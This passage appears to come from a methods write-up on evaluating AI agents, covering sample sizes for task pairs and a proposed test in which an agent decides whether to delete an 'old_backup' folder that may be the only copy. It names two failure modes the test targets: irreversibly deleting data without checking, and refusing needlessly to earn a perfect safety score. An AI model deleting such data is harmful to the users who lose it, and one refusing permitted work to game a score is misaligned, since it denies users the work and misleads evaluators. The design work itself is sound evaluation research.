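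Measuring the effect of the new names precisely requires many tasks. Suppose the effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 pairs of tasks, the standard error of the average effect would be 30/√100 = 3 points, so the 95% interval would extend about six points either way. With ten pairs, it would extend at least 19 points either way, which is too wide to detect most realistic effects. Each agent should also attempt each version of a task about ten times, so that researchers can calculate how often it succeeds five times out of five.

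Renaming programs tests how an agent handles unfamiliar tools, but not how it handles missing knowledge about a machine's purpose. To test the latter, the researchers could place an `old_backup` folder in every container and vary what it is for. In some containers, another copy would exist and the agent could safely delete the folder. In others, a note would say that this was the only copy. In a third group, only a simulated colleague would know what the folder was for, and would answer if asked. The task would be fair because the agent could always get the fact it needs.

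The tests would have to compare the whole disk before and after each run, not just check free space. They should also count unnecessary refusals as failures. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect safety score by deleting nothing and leaving the disk full.
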